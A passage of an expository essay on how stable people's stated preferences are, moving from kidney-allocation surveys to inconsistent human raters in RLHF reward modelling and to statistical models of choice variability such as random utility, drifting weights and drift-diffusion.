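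Measured stability also depends on how the model is fitted. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* reported an average retest reliability of 0.43 in similar tasks when the analysis treated each session's estimates as exact. The average rose to 0.64 when a single model covered both sessions and allowed for uncertainty in the estimates.

Other features of the kidney studies could bias the results in either direction. Only 35% of the people recruited for Study Two completed every question in all ten sessions, and the 2025 study's analysis includes fewer than a third of its participants. People who keep coming back are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, so the samples may overstate how stable most people's answers are. But the participants were also laypeople deciding about hypothetical patients. Doctors who allocate real organs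 might have firmer views or find the same choices harder.

### Close calls are the most informative

As in other surveys, people answer close calls least consistently, but these answers also provide the most information about the weights. The comparisons on which a person is evenly split form her decision boundary. She would choose Patient A on one side of it and Patient B on the other. Estimating her weights requires locating this boundary.

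In a Bradley–Terry model, if the differences between the patients are held fixed, the information an answer gives about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. An answer to an evenly balanced question therefore gives about 25 times as much information as an answer to a question the person would answer the same way 99% of the time.

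Dropping the unstable questions would therefore remove the best evidence. The harm their instability does depends on its source. If a person's weights are constant and only her errors are random, the model already accounts for wavering near the boundary. The wavering is even useful, since an even split in her answers on a pair shows that she considers the two patients about equally deserving. But if her weights differ from day to day, a session with many close choices will give a precise estimate of that day's weights and little information about next week's.

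Standard survey design also favours close choices. *A Comparison of Ordered Categorical versus Discrete Choices*, a survey of blood donors, used the most common kind of efficient design for choice experiments. One of that design's four principles is utility balance, which means making the options about equally attractive. But such questions are tiring. *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* found that the mental demands of efficient designs made respondents more likely to use shortcuts, especially if they could not read. A common shortcut is to ignore one of the attributes, so a question meant to reveal how someone trades off two attributes may lead her to avoid the trade-off.

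Active learning extends the search for close calls by using a person's earlier answers to choose her next question. In simulations published in 2024, Keswani and colleagues tested two versions. One estimates the decision boundary from the answers so far and selects the pair closest to it. The other, which is Bayesian, tracks the range of models that could explain the answers and selects the question that would narrow that range most. Both are meant to learn a person's weights from fewer questions than random selection would need.

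The simulations tested two kinds of variation. In the first, the simulated person had constant weights, but a random error sometimes changed her choice after she had compared the patients. The Bayesian version learned faster than random questioning, even when the errors were large. In the second, her weights themselves varied from question to question around a fixed average. At almost every level of this variation, neither version of active learning did better than random questioning. An analyst who has questioned someone only once will find it hard to tell which kind of variation is present.

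Choosing the wrong kind of model causes similar trouble. When the simulated person followed if-then rules but the method assumed a weighted sum, active learning with few attributes did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because it chose questions near a boundary that the person did not have.

Boerstler and colleagues say that one session may be enough if there is good reason to expect clear preferences on the decisions at hand, but that researchers should repeat the questions on different days if the decisions are difficult and a lot depends on them. A hospital that wants software to choose between two similar patients faces these difficult decisions, since the easy cases hardly need a model.

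### What a model of one person can still do

An imprecise model of an individual can still be useful. Glockner and Pachur (2012) fitted a standard model of risky choice, called cumulative prospect theory, to each participant's choices between gambles in two sessions a week apart. The model's parameters, which describe how a person weighs gains, losses and probabilities, all correlated across the two sessions. A version fitted to each individual also predicted choices better than one with the same parameters for everybody. In the kidney data, too, networks trained on one person's answers predicted that person better than GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, although GPT-2 is also a different kind of model.

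Accurate predictions do not guarantee that a model's weights are right. As *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* (2012) points out, a model's parameters can compensate for one another, so two quite different sets may describe almost the same preferences. This is a good reason to compare models' predictions as well as their weights, as *Moral Change or Noise?* and its predecessor did. The 2012 paper developed a stability measure that accounts for this and applied it to 86 people tested a month apart. Even by this measure, about a third changed significantly, though the average estimates were remarkably stable. An analyst therefore has better grounds for using a fitted model to predict choices than for inferring moral priorities from its weights.

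Asking people for their weights does not solve the problem, because the weights they report can differ from those fitted to their answers. In the 2025 study, participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each attribute had influenced them. The ratings differed most from the fitted models in the two groups with the most stable answers, although the difference between groups was only borderline significant. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people in these two groups relied on very few attributes but reported that more had mattered.

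An analyst with few answers from one person can also use other people's answers, as in the hierarchical method that Schaaf and colleagues used. *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models* found that this method made individual estimates more stable over time in two models of risky choice, but had no consistent advantage on other measures. Part of the extra stability may come from pulling everyone's estimates towards the group average. This helps when a person's unusual answers are mistakes, but it is a drawback in a tool meant to reflect how one doctor differs from her colleagues.

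The alternative is to ask her more questions. When errors are random, the uncertainty in the estimated weights shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers. An average session in the 2025 study took 22 minutes, so four times as many answers would take about an hour and a half. Spreading the questions over four days would also show whether her weights changed from day to day.

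## Does the same problem affect the human feedback used to train AI?

A tool that copies one doctor's priorities needs hundreds of answers from that doctor. Companies that train language models instead collect answers from many people, called raters or annotators, and usually ask each person about an item only once.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides training on human feedback into four steps. Raters compare or score outputs for a quality such as helpfulness. If several people judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments. The developer then trains a reward model to predict the judgments. Finally, the developer uses the reward model's scores to adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

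The reward model is usually a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network replaces the weighted sum. The network reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score, r. For each pair of replies, training tries to make this loss small:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here σ is the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. If the chosen reply scores 1 point higher than the other, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the other's. After training on many thousands of pairs, the network can score replies that nobody has judged.

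The widely used datasets of human feedback almost never show whether a rater would give the same answer again. This is because repeating a question costs as much as asking about a new pair of responses and, on the usual assumptions, adds little. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Humans Help LLMs* that developers treat each answer as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that one answer per pair is then enough.

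### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' replies out of 100. They found 683 pairs of near-duplicate items that the same person had scored, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. By that measure, 136 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but only 65 of those contained identical replies. In the other 71, the replies differed, and the rater may have had a good reason to prefer one.

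For a stricter test, they kept only cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. They sorted these into four categories, drawing on research such as Converse's and Zaller's on political opinions.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
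| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a criticism of people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often raters contradict themselves. The categories also depend heavily on content. The researchers classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference anyone might hold about them. They count the close match between content and category as evidence for their scheme, but content was one of the criteria they used to assign the categories. A rater who scores a greeting 10 one day and 100 another may have judged it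 first as uninformative and then as faultless.

Random scores for greetings probably do little harm. Ghafouri and colleagues worry most about contested values, but only four of the 44 cases involved such values.

Their second dataset has more material of that kind. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, and deliberately chose many borderline requests. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent despite different wording.

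| Subject of the two requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Raters who moved more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Across the three pairs, 71% of raters stayed within 15 points and 17% moved by more than 30. For the app, large individual changes cancelled out. For the reactor, the average was 15 points lower with the second wording, and one rater went from 100 to 0. The first wording mentioned ignoring alarms, while the second referred to maximising power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher judged these requests equivalent, but some raters may have seen a real difference.

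The paper also reports inconsistencies in 240 of the 673 comparisons in this dataset (36%), but that count includes four more pairs in which one request was meant to be worse. By the paper's own detailed coding, the rater correctly gave the worse request a clearly higher score in about 106 of the 240. Only 8% of ratings on those four pairs differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction.

### Leaving out the inconsistent raters

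Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They measured each rater's inconsistency on a theme, such as child harm or privacy, as follows:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of her ratings picked at random

They then split the raters at the median by consistency and simulated panels of five, which called a request harmful if most members rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, about 11%, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these, 28 out of 150. The paper does not compare removing the less consistent raters with removing half the raters at random, which would also change some verdicts in a dataset full of borderline requests.

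The more consistent half also rated requests as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the other half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness rather than random.

Their measure may produce part of this result. Suppose a theme contains a mild, a borderline and a severe request, and two raters score each request once. One gives them 20, 50 and 90, and the other gives them 90, 95 and 100. If the two raters' scores vary about equally across the whole dataset, the first rater looks far less consistent, although she may just distinguish more carefully between degrees of harm.

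### Choices that people do not recognise

Psychologists have also tested how firmly people hold a choice by secretly swapping what they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time and had still not detected 70% after the experiment. Some justified their choice with features that only the wrong face had. The researchers called this choice blindness, and later found it with tastes, smells and moral opinions.

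Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of human feedback used to train AI. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of replies. After four of these comparisons, the next page showed the reply the worker had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 workers missed all four.

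These people may have had real preferences even though they didn't object. To object, a participant had to remember a text she had read once, notice that the one on screen was different, and be willing to tell the researcher about the mistake. She could fail at any of these steps and still choose the same reply if asked again.

The justifications suggest that many participants retained something of their first choice. Wu used language models to classify them and checked the results by hand. In 69 of the 200 trials, the reasons fitted the reply the participant had originally chosen, and in 42 they fitted the swapped one. In another 71, they were too vague to classify ("Good response. I like it"). Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also reports evidence from pupil size and behaviour that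 people can detect swaps without saying so.

In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) tested separately whether people notice changes to their ratings and whether they remember the originals. Their 88 participants rated how likeable 20 faces looked, on a ten-point scale, and later explained some of the ratings. The researchers altered three ratings by three points each, and participants missed about 41% of the alterations. When the researchers then said they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals, participants gave the altered number in only 3% of trials.

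A swap can also change what people prefer. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people liked a rejected option more seconds after a swap had led them to believe they had chosen it. Such preferences change easily, but ordinary raters do not face swaps, and the developer records the choice they actually made.

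Wu's experiment casts doubt on asking raters for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues proposed this as a way to tell a change of mind from noise in the kidney studies. If people can give fluent reasons for the option they rejected, their reasons are weak evidence that they would choose the same way again.

### Asking raters again

A direct test would ask people the same question again. Wu lists this as future work, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One reply drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later.

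| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One reply "slightly" better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| One reply "much" better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

People were more consistent when they felt strongly, but they still abandoned about a quarter of their strong preferences. This bears on a common defence of human feedback, that most comparisons involve clear differences in quality. With so few answers, chance could easily explain the gap between strong and slight preferences. The pairs also differed mainly in how they used personal information, which is partly a matter of taste. People would probably be more consistent when judging whether a reply gets a fact right.

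Clear differences may not be the norm in training data, though. Liu and colleagues estimated how evenly people would split on the pairs of replies in four public datasets. In three of them, the estimated split was close to even for most pairs. An even split could mean that each rater is unsure, or that half the raters firmly prefer one reply and half firmly prefer the other.

Retests would also help developers work out how accurate a reward model could be. The one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences. Suppose that the 74% retest agreement applies to all strong preferences. If everyone is equally consistent, each person picks their usual side about 85% of the time, which is the highest accuracy any model could reach. If some people always pick the same side and the rest choose at random, the limit is 74%, and the model has nearly reached it.

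### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To test how much unstable answers might matter, Wu reversed some of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons, then trained two reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for chosen and rejected replies. Halving the gap for the larger model required reversing 33%. Yet the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs with unaltered labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the training labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

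Wu considers this dangerous, because developers usually check accuracy and would miss the damage. But a smaller gap is partly what a good model should produce. If a share f of labels is reversed at random, the proportion of labels favouring a reply changes from p to

p′ = ½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½)

Suppose 80% of raters prefer reply A, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. If a fifth of the labels are reversed, 68% favour A and the gap falls to 0.75, but A still ranks first. As long as fewer than half the labels are reversed, enough data will recover the right order.

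Labeling errors are harder to recover from when they fall mainly on one kind of pair. Wu used a reward model's scores to find the clearest and the closest pairs, then reversed the labels in each group separately. The table shows how often the small model trained on these labels ranked test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels.

| Labels reversed | Test pairs ranked differently |
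|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Errors on close pairs did by far the most harm, probably because models learn most from those pairs. In the loss formula, a pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(d), the probability that the model gives to the answer labeled worse. This factor is 0.5 for a tied pair and 0.05 for a pair that the model already scores 3 points apart in the order the label gives. This can't be the full explanation, since a clear pair with the wrong label has the largest effect, with a factor of 0.95.

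People also change their answers most on close pairs, so this result is the most worrying one for human feedback. But Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas raters who could not decide would get only about half of them "wrong". When two replies are equally good, neither label is an error.

Wu also used the altered reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate replies to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. But the altered model's scores for its picks still rose as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who relied on those scores would think the selection was working.

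### Averaging and better noise models

More ratings would not remove the effect of wording, although many developers expect such errors to average out. Random errors largely do, even with one rater per pair, because a reward model learns from many similar pairs. With a thousand ratings of each reactor request, though, the difference in wording would probably still keep the averages about 15 points apart.

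A more ambitious reply is that statisticians can model the errors, for instance by estimating each rater's strictness and reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistency in their data leans towards permissiveness, which standard noise models handle badly. But a model that estimates strictness separately for each rater could handle much of that.

Their other objection is stronger. If someone prefers A in 75% of contexts, a random utility model, which treats an option's value as partly random, can represent this as a weak preference. But it would represent a non-attitude in the same way.

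When each person answers only once, the data often cannot show whether raters have stable but different preferences or are choosing at random. Suppose that raters split evenly between a blunt reply and a gentle one. If half always prefer the blunt reply and half always prefer the gentle one, the developer should offer both styles. If every rater is choosing at random, personalising the system would only fit it to noise. A Bradley–Terry model gives the two replies equal scores in both cases. If the developer asked the same raters again, all of them would repeat their first answer in the first case, but only about half would in the second.

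### Giving some raters more weight

Developers could also give more weight to the votes of reliable raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each comparison has a hidden correct answer. Its method guesses these answers from the votes, estimates how often each rater matches them, and uses those estimates to improve the guesses, repeating until the estimates stop changing. It drops pairs that look like ties and gives contested pairs less weight in training. If five raters are equally reliable, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51.

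They tested this on two datasets, two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and three training methods. Scores on automatic benchmarks rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. The largest gains came where ordinary training had worked badly. In one case, a model's win rate against a reference model rose from 12% with ordinary training to 26%, still below the 32% it had achieved before any of this training.

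The method scores raters on how well they agree with other people, not on how consistent they are. A rater with a stable minority view gets a low reliability score, while one who wavers but usually agrees with the majority gets a high one. Whether this is acceptable depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, those who provide evidence about some fact, and those who have authority as representatives of the public. Down-weighting someone who misjudges a fact is reasonable. If raters are representatives, down-weighting takes away part of someone's vote, and the filter in PluriHarms would have taken votes mainly from the more permissive half.

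Weighting people by how well they agree with themselves avoids penalising stable minorities. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots' behaviour in social situations, does this by repeating 20 of its 1,800 scenarios, but it uses the weights to score systems, not to train them. Liu and colleagues propose repeated items as a way to monitor raters. In their model, the chance that two answers match is:

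agreement = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

Here η is the share of items that the rater judges carefully, and δ is the chance that she answers at random even when careful. They expect δ to be small. But the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies that η(1 − δ) is 0.36. If δ were zero, the ten volunteers would have been careful only 36% of the time, which is hard to believe given that they came back for a second session. If they were always careful, δ would be 0.64. A company that paid bonuses for consistency could therefore penalise careful people who happened to get items where the options were close.

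### Does filtering improve the trained model?

Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether the same problem affects the human feedback used to train AI. The nearest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who removed the comparisons that raters had felt least confident about. This raised one benchmark score from 43.7% to 45.2% and another from 35.6% to 36.1%, but lowered a third from 39.5% to 38.7%. Confidence differs from stability, but these small changes give little reason to expect much from filtering comparisons by either.

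The data for a proper test would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, the standard error of a typical rater's agreement rate would be about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify most raters who answer at random, but not to rank the rest. The developer could then train one model on all the answers, one on the answers of consistent raters, and one on a random sample of the same size as the consistent raters' set. The random sample would help separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having less data.

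Judging the results would be harder because consistent raters are easier to predict. A model trained on their answers will seem more accurate if the test answers also come from consistent raters. A fair test needs new judgments from people the filter did not select, preferably collected more than once. It should also include fully training a language model, which Wu did not attempt, and the professional raters large companies employ, whose retest agreement is unknown.

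## How can a model represent answers that vary from one occasion to the next?

Suppose the health authority questions one respondent on many days, and she chooses the life-years option half the time. A model with a single weight sets it at 0.5. Policies A and B are then worth 5 points each and the compromise C is worth 6, so the model recommends C.

If her real weight is 0.5 and the variation in her answers is error, C is the right choice. But she might have two moods that come up equally often, giving life-years a weight of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A is then worth 9 points to her in the first mood, and B is worth 9 in the second. C is worth 6 in both moods, so she would not choose it in either.

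C may still be the best compromise if she has to live with one policy throughout, because it averages 6 over her moods while A and B average 5. This assumes that a point in one mood is worth as much as a point in the other. Software that made a fresh decision every day could instead follow her mood and score 9 each time.

### What varies in each kind of model

In a random utility model, the weights stay fixed and the error changes:

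U(a) = V(a) + ε

V(a) is the weighted sum from before, ε is a new error each time, and the person picks the option with the highest V(a) + ε. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, this is the Bradley–Terry model. It is usually taken to mean that the person has settled values but misreads a number or adds imprecisely. Under this model, their answers should vary most when the options are nearly equal in value, and should differ no more after a week than after a minute.

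A random preference model puts the variation in the weight. She draws a new w on each occasion and applies it without error. Since she prefers A to C whenever w is above 0.6,

P(A over C) = P(w > 0.6)

If her weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, she chooses A 60% of the time. A weight that varies in this way fits Zaller and Feldman's idea that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind.

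Weights can also drift, so that today's weight is yesterday's plus a small random shock:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + shockₜ

This describes someone whose views move gradually. Because the shocks add up, an estimate becomes less reliable as it ages. Suppose C overtakes A when the weight falls below 0.6. If the weight is 0.65 today and the daily shocks have a standard deviation of 0.02, the chance that it will be below 0.6 is less than 1% tomorrow and about a third in 30 days.

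A weight that drifted freely would eventually leave the range from 0 to 1. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, avoids this in a model of gambling by mixing the old value with a random draw from a fixed range:

new value = k × old value + (1 − k) × random draw

With k at 1 the value never changes, and with k at 0 it is new in every session.

Evidence accumulation models describe a single decision as it unfolds. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence starts at zero and changes from moment to moment:

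evidence(t + 1) = evidence(t) + d + noise

Here d is the drift rate, which is larger the more the person prefers A to C. ("Drift" in this model means the trend within one decision, not a change of weights over weeks.) She chooses A if the evidence reaches an upper boundary, b, and C if it reaches −b. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then:

log-odds(A over C) = 2bd

average decision time = (b/d) × tanh(bd)

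The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as bd grows. The choices follow the same pattern as in a Bradley–Terry model, but the response times add information. They are longer when the options are almost equally preferred, and they can distinguish a strong preference applied hastily from a weak one applied carefully. Someone with twice the drift rate and half the boundary has the same choice probabilities but takes a quarter of the time.

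Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed in 1993, attributes the noise to shifts in a person's attention between aspects of the options. While she thinks about life-years, the evidence moves towards A, and while she thinks about fairness, it moves towards C. Her weight on life-years is roughly the share of her attention they get, and her answer depends partly on what she happened to be thinking about before the evidence reached a boundary.

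### Telling the models apart

Repeating a question within a session and again on later days can separate moods from errors. The table shows the expected retest agreement on the authority's question, which sets 4 points of life-years against 4 of fairness. As before, the log-odds of choosing life-years are 4w − 2. In every row, the respondent chooses life-years half the time overall.

| What varies | Same session | Next day | Ten days later |
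|---|---|---|---|
| Only error, around a weight of 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A new mood for every question (0.9 or 0.1), plus error | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A new mood every day, plus error | 72% | 50% | 50% |
| A mood with a 10% chance of switching each day, plus error | 72% | 68% | 52% |

Birnbaum collected data of this kind from 22 students, who chose between gambles in 30 short sessions, all within two hours. Each choice came up twice per session. He treats mismatches within a session as errors, on the assumption that preferences hold still for a few minutes. If each answer has a chance e of being an error, then:

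share of mismatched pairs within a session = 2e(1 − e)

A mismatch rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. Further mismatches between sessions suggest that the person's preferences changed. For 21 of the 22 students, answers differed more the further apart two sessions were, and the trend was statistically significant for 14 of those 21. Birnbaum found evidence of changing preferences in 14 students. Neither constant weights with constant errors nor a fresh draw for every question would produce this trend.

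One of his students gave inconsistent answers for 21 sessions and then settled into a pattern. The options included X, which paid $15 with a two-thirds chance and $3 otherwise; Y, which paid $10 for certain; and Z, which paid $27 with a one-third chance and $5 otherwise. In the last eight sessions the student always chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Someone who always picked the option more likely to pay more would make the same choices. No value model can represent these preferences, even though they were perfectly consistent from session to session, because they are circular.

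A person's overall choice shares can also look circular even if her ranking never is. Suppose she ranks the options X, Y, Z on a third of occasions, Y, Z, X on another third, and Z, X, Y on the rest. She will choose X over Y two-thirds of the time, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) simulated people with drifting preferences, some with circular rankings and some without, and showed that choice shares may not distinguish the two groups. To tell them apart, an analyst has to look at which answers occur together in the same session. When there are few repetitions, *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples* (Birnbaum, 2012) proposes counting the choices that reverse between each pair of repetitions and calculating the variance of those counts. If preferences shift in blocks, some pairs will match closely and others hardly at all,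 which makes the variance larger.

A researcher can distinguish the first two rows of the table, a constant weight of 0.5 and a new mood for every question, by offering all three policies at once, but not by repeating questions. In the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options, a respondent with a constant weight of 0.5 picks C 45% of the time, while one with two moods picks it 18% of the time.

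Models can also be tested with an option that is worse in every respect. Say the authority adds policy D, which scores 5 on both life-years and fairness. Policy C scores 6 on both, so no weight could favour D, and a random preference model predicts that nobody will ever choose it. In the authority's Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing C over D are only 0.5, which predicts that people will choose D 38% of the time. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, put the typical rate of such choices at 1–2% when the option is obviously worse.

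Birnbaum gives an older example of the same difficulty. Someone is equally likely to choose a trip to Paris or Rome. She will always take Rome plus $1 over Rome alone, yet the dollar hardly affects her choice between Rome and Paris. A Bradley–Terry model implies that if she nearly always chooses Rome plus $1 over Rome alone, she will also nearly always choose it over Paris.

Random preferences alone don't fit either, since people sometimes choose the inferior option. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, conclude that models need both varying preferences and response errors. *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* compared several combinations using 90 choices from each person in two groups of 46. The best model had random preferences plus occasional lapses, which became rarer as people gained experience.

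However, people do not always choose an inferior option out of inattention. Five of Birnbaum's 22 students chose the inferior option more than half the time. Two did so every time, and their answers to repeated questions agreed 99% of the time. These two seem to have followed a rule of choosing the gamble with the narrower range of prizes, which led them to prefer a certain $8 to equal chances of $8, $9 and $10.

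Response times are harder to interpret. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, a person's unusual answers take as long on average as her usual ones. Yet participants in the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues took longer over their unusual answers. A drift rate that varies between occasions could explain this, because unusual answers would come mostly when the drift was weak, and that would suggest that the weights vary. But the averages would also differ if nobody's weights varied, because people who found the pair close would have been slower and given more of the unusual answers. To rule this out, an analyst would have to compare each person's response times for her unusual answers with those for her usual ones.

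### When the model leaves out one kind of variation

Misidentifying the source of variation can bias the weights as well as the predictions. Bhatia and Loomes imagine someone choosing between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. She prefers the $5 if α, a parameter that determines her attitude to risk, is below 1, and the gamble if it is above 1. Suppose α is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4 on each occasion. She then prefers the $5 on 60% of occasions, but with a standard amount of random error added, she chooses the gamble 53% of the time.

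Errors are equally likely to favour either option, but they often change her choice when α is low, because she then prefers the certain $5 only slightly. They rarely change it when α is high, because she then strongly prefers the gamble. An analyst who went by her most frequent choice would therefore call her a risk-taker.

The same problem affects comparisons between people. Bhatia and Loomes describe a man who takes the gamble 53% of the time and a woman who takes it 47% of the time. If his preferences vary more than hers, he could be more risk-averse than she is on average. Developers who compare groups of raters by how often they approve of a reply could make a similar mistake.

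### Does random variation explain preference reversals?

If choices and prices both vary at random, some preference reversals will occur by chance. In *Preference reversals and probabilistic choice*, Blavatskyy argues that such variation can also produce more reversals in one direction than in the other, even if people set prices without bias.

Loomes and Pogrebna show how a similar imbalance can arise in choices alone. Suppose people find a likely bet and a long shot equally attractive, and value each at the same sum of money on average, but vary more in their choices about the long shot. Each person chooses the long shot over a slightly larger sum 27% of the time, and the likely bet over that larger sum 7% of the time. The chance that someone chooses the long shot over the larger sum, the larger sum over the likely bet, and the likely bet over the long shot is then 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or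 about 13%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or about 3%. These people would appear to have circular preferences, although they do not.

To find out how much of the real effect this explains, Loomes and Pogrebna asked people the same questions repeatedly. In their main experiment, 184 people chose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. They also chose between each bet and sums from £4 to £11, four times for each sum. The researchers used these choices to estimate the sum at which each person would take the bet half the time. Finally, the participants valued each bet directly four times by moving a slider. The instructions did not mention buying or selling.

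| Value of each bet taken from | Chose likely bet, valued long shot higher | Chose long shot, valued likely bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | 12 people | 1 person |
| Direct valuations | 117 people | 1 person |

Reversals nearly disappeared when both tasks involved choosing. Almost two-thirds of people reversed when they stated values instead, even though Loomes and Pogrebna used each person's median valuation, which removes much of the random error. Eighty-five people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the likely bet could pay, yet chose the likely bet all eight times. Blavatskyy's model allows some reversals this extreme, but not with these bets.

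The average value of the long shot was £6.55 according to people's choices and £18.32 according to their direct valuations. For the likely bet the figures were £8.18 and £8.87. So people valued both bets more highly when they stated a value directly, whereas Tversky and colleagues had concluded that people underprice the likely one.

People who put a high value on this long shot also put a high value on a similar one, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the direct valuations were not careless. But the two methods' values for the same long shot had a correlation of just 0.17. Choosing and valuing each seem fairly orderly, and largely unrelated to each other.

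This is also a problem for an explanation based on decision field theory. Joseph Johnson and Busemeyer suggested that people price a bet by comparing it with one sum after another, starting halfway between its prizes and stopping when neither the bet nor the sum seems clearly better. They would start at £25 for the long shot and £6 for the likely bet, and would tend to stop too early. If pricing were a series of choices, the people whose choices implied the highest values should also have stated the highest prices, but the two were only weakly related. Loomes and Pogrebna do not offer a replacement model.

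A model of random variation can therefore describe how someone's choices differ from day to day, but it will not let a government use a survey of what people would pay to predict what they would choose. The government would need a separate model for each task and would still have to decide which one to use.

### Giving recent answers more weight

If preferences drift, old answers should count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this to human feedback on AI. They multiply each answer's contribution to the usual training loss by a discount:

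loss = −γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ × ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

T is the current time, t is when the rater answered, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, an answer about 14 time steps old counts half as much as a new one. As γ approaches 1, all answers come to count equally, as they do in the ordinary method.

Tests of the method on language models used simulated changes in preference. In one test, the preferences came from one reward model up to some point and from another afterwards. Discounting older answers improved accuracy on current preferences by up to 20 percentage points when the change was large and recent. In another test, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and about 55% without it. Telling the language model when each answer was given made little difference.

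These simulations suited the method because the preferences moved in only one direction. In one set of tests, the researchers used the date of the change to set γ. Their mathematical guarantee also assumes a known limit on how much preferences can change in total. A developer with real raters would not know the date or the limit.

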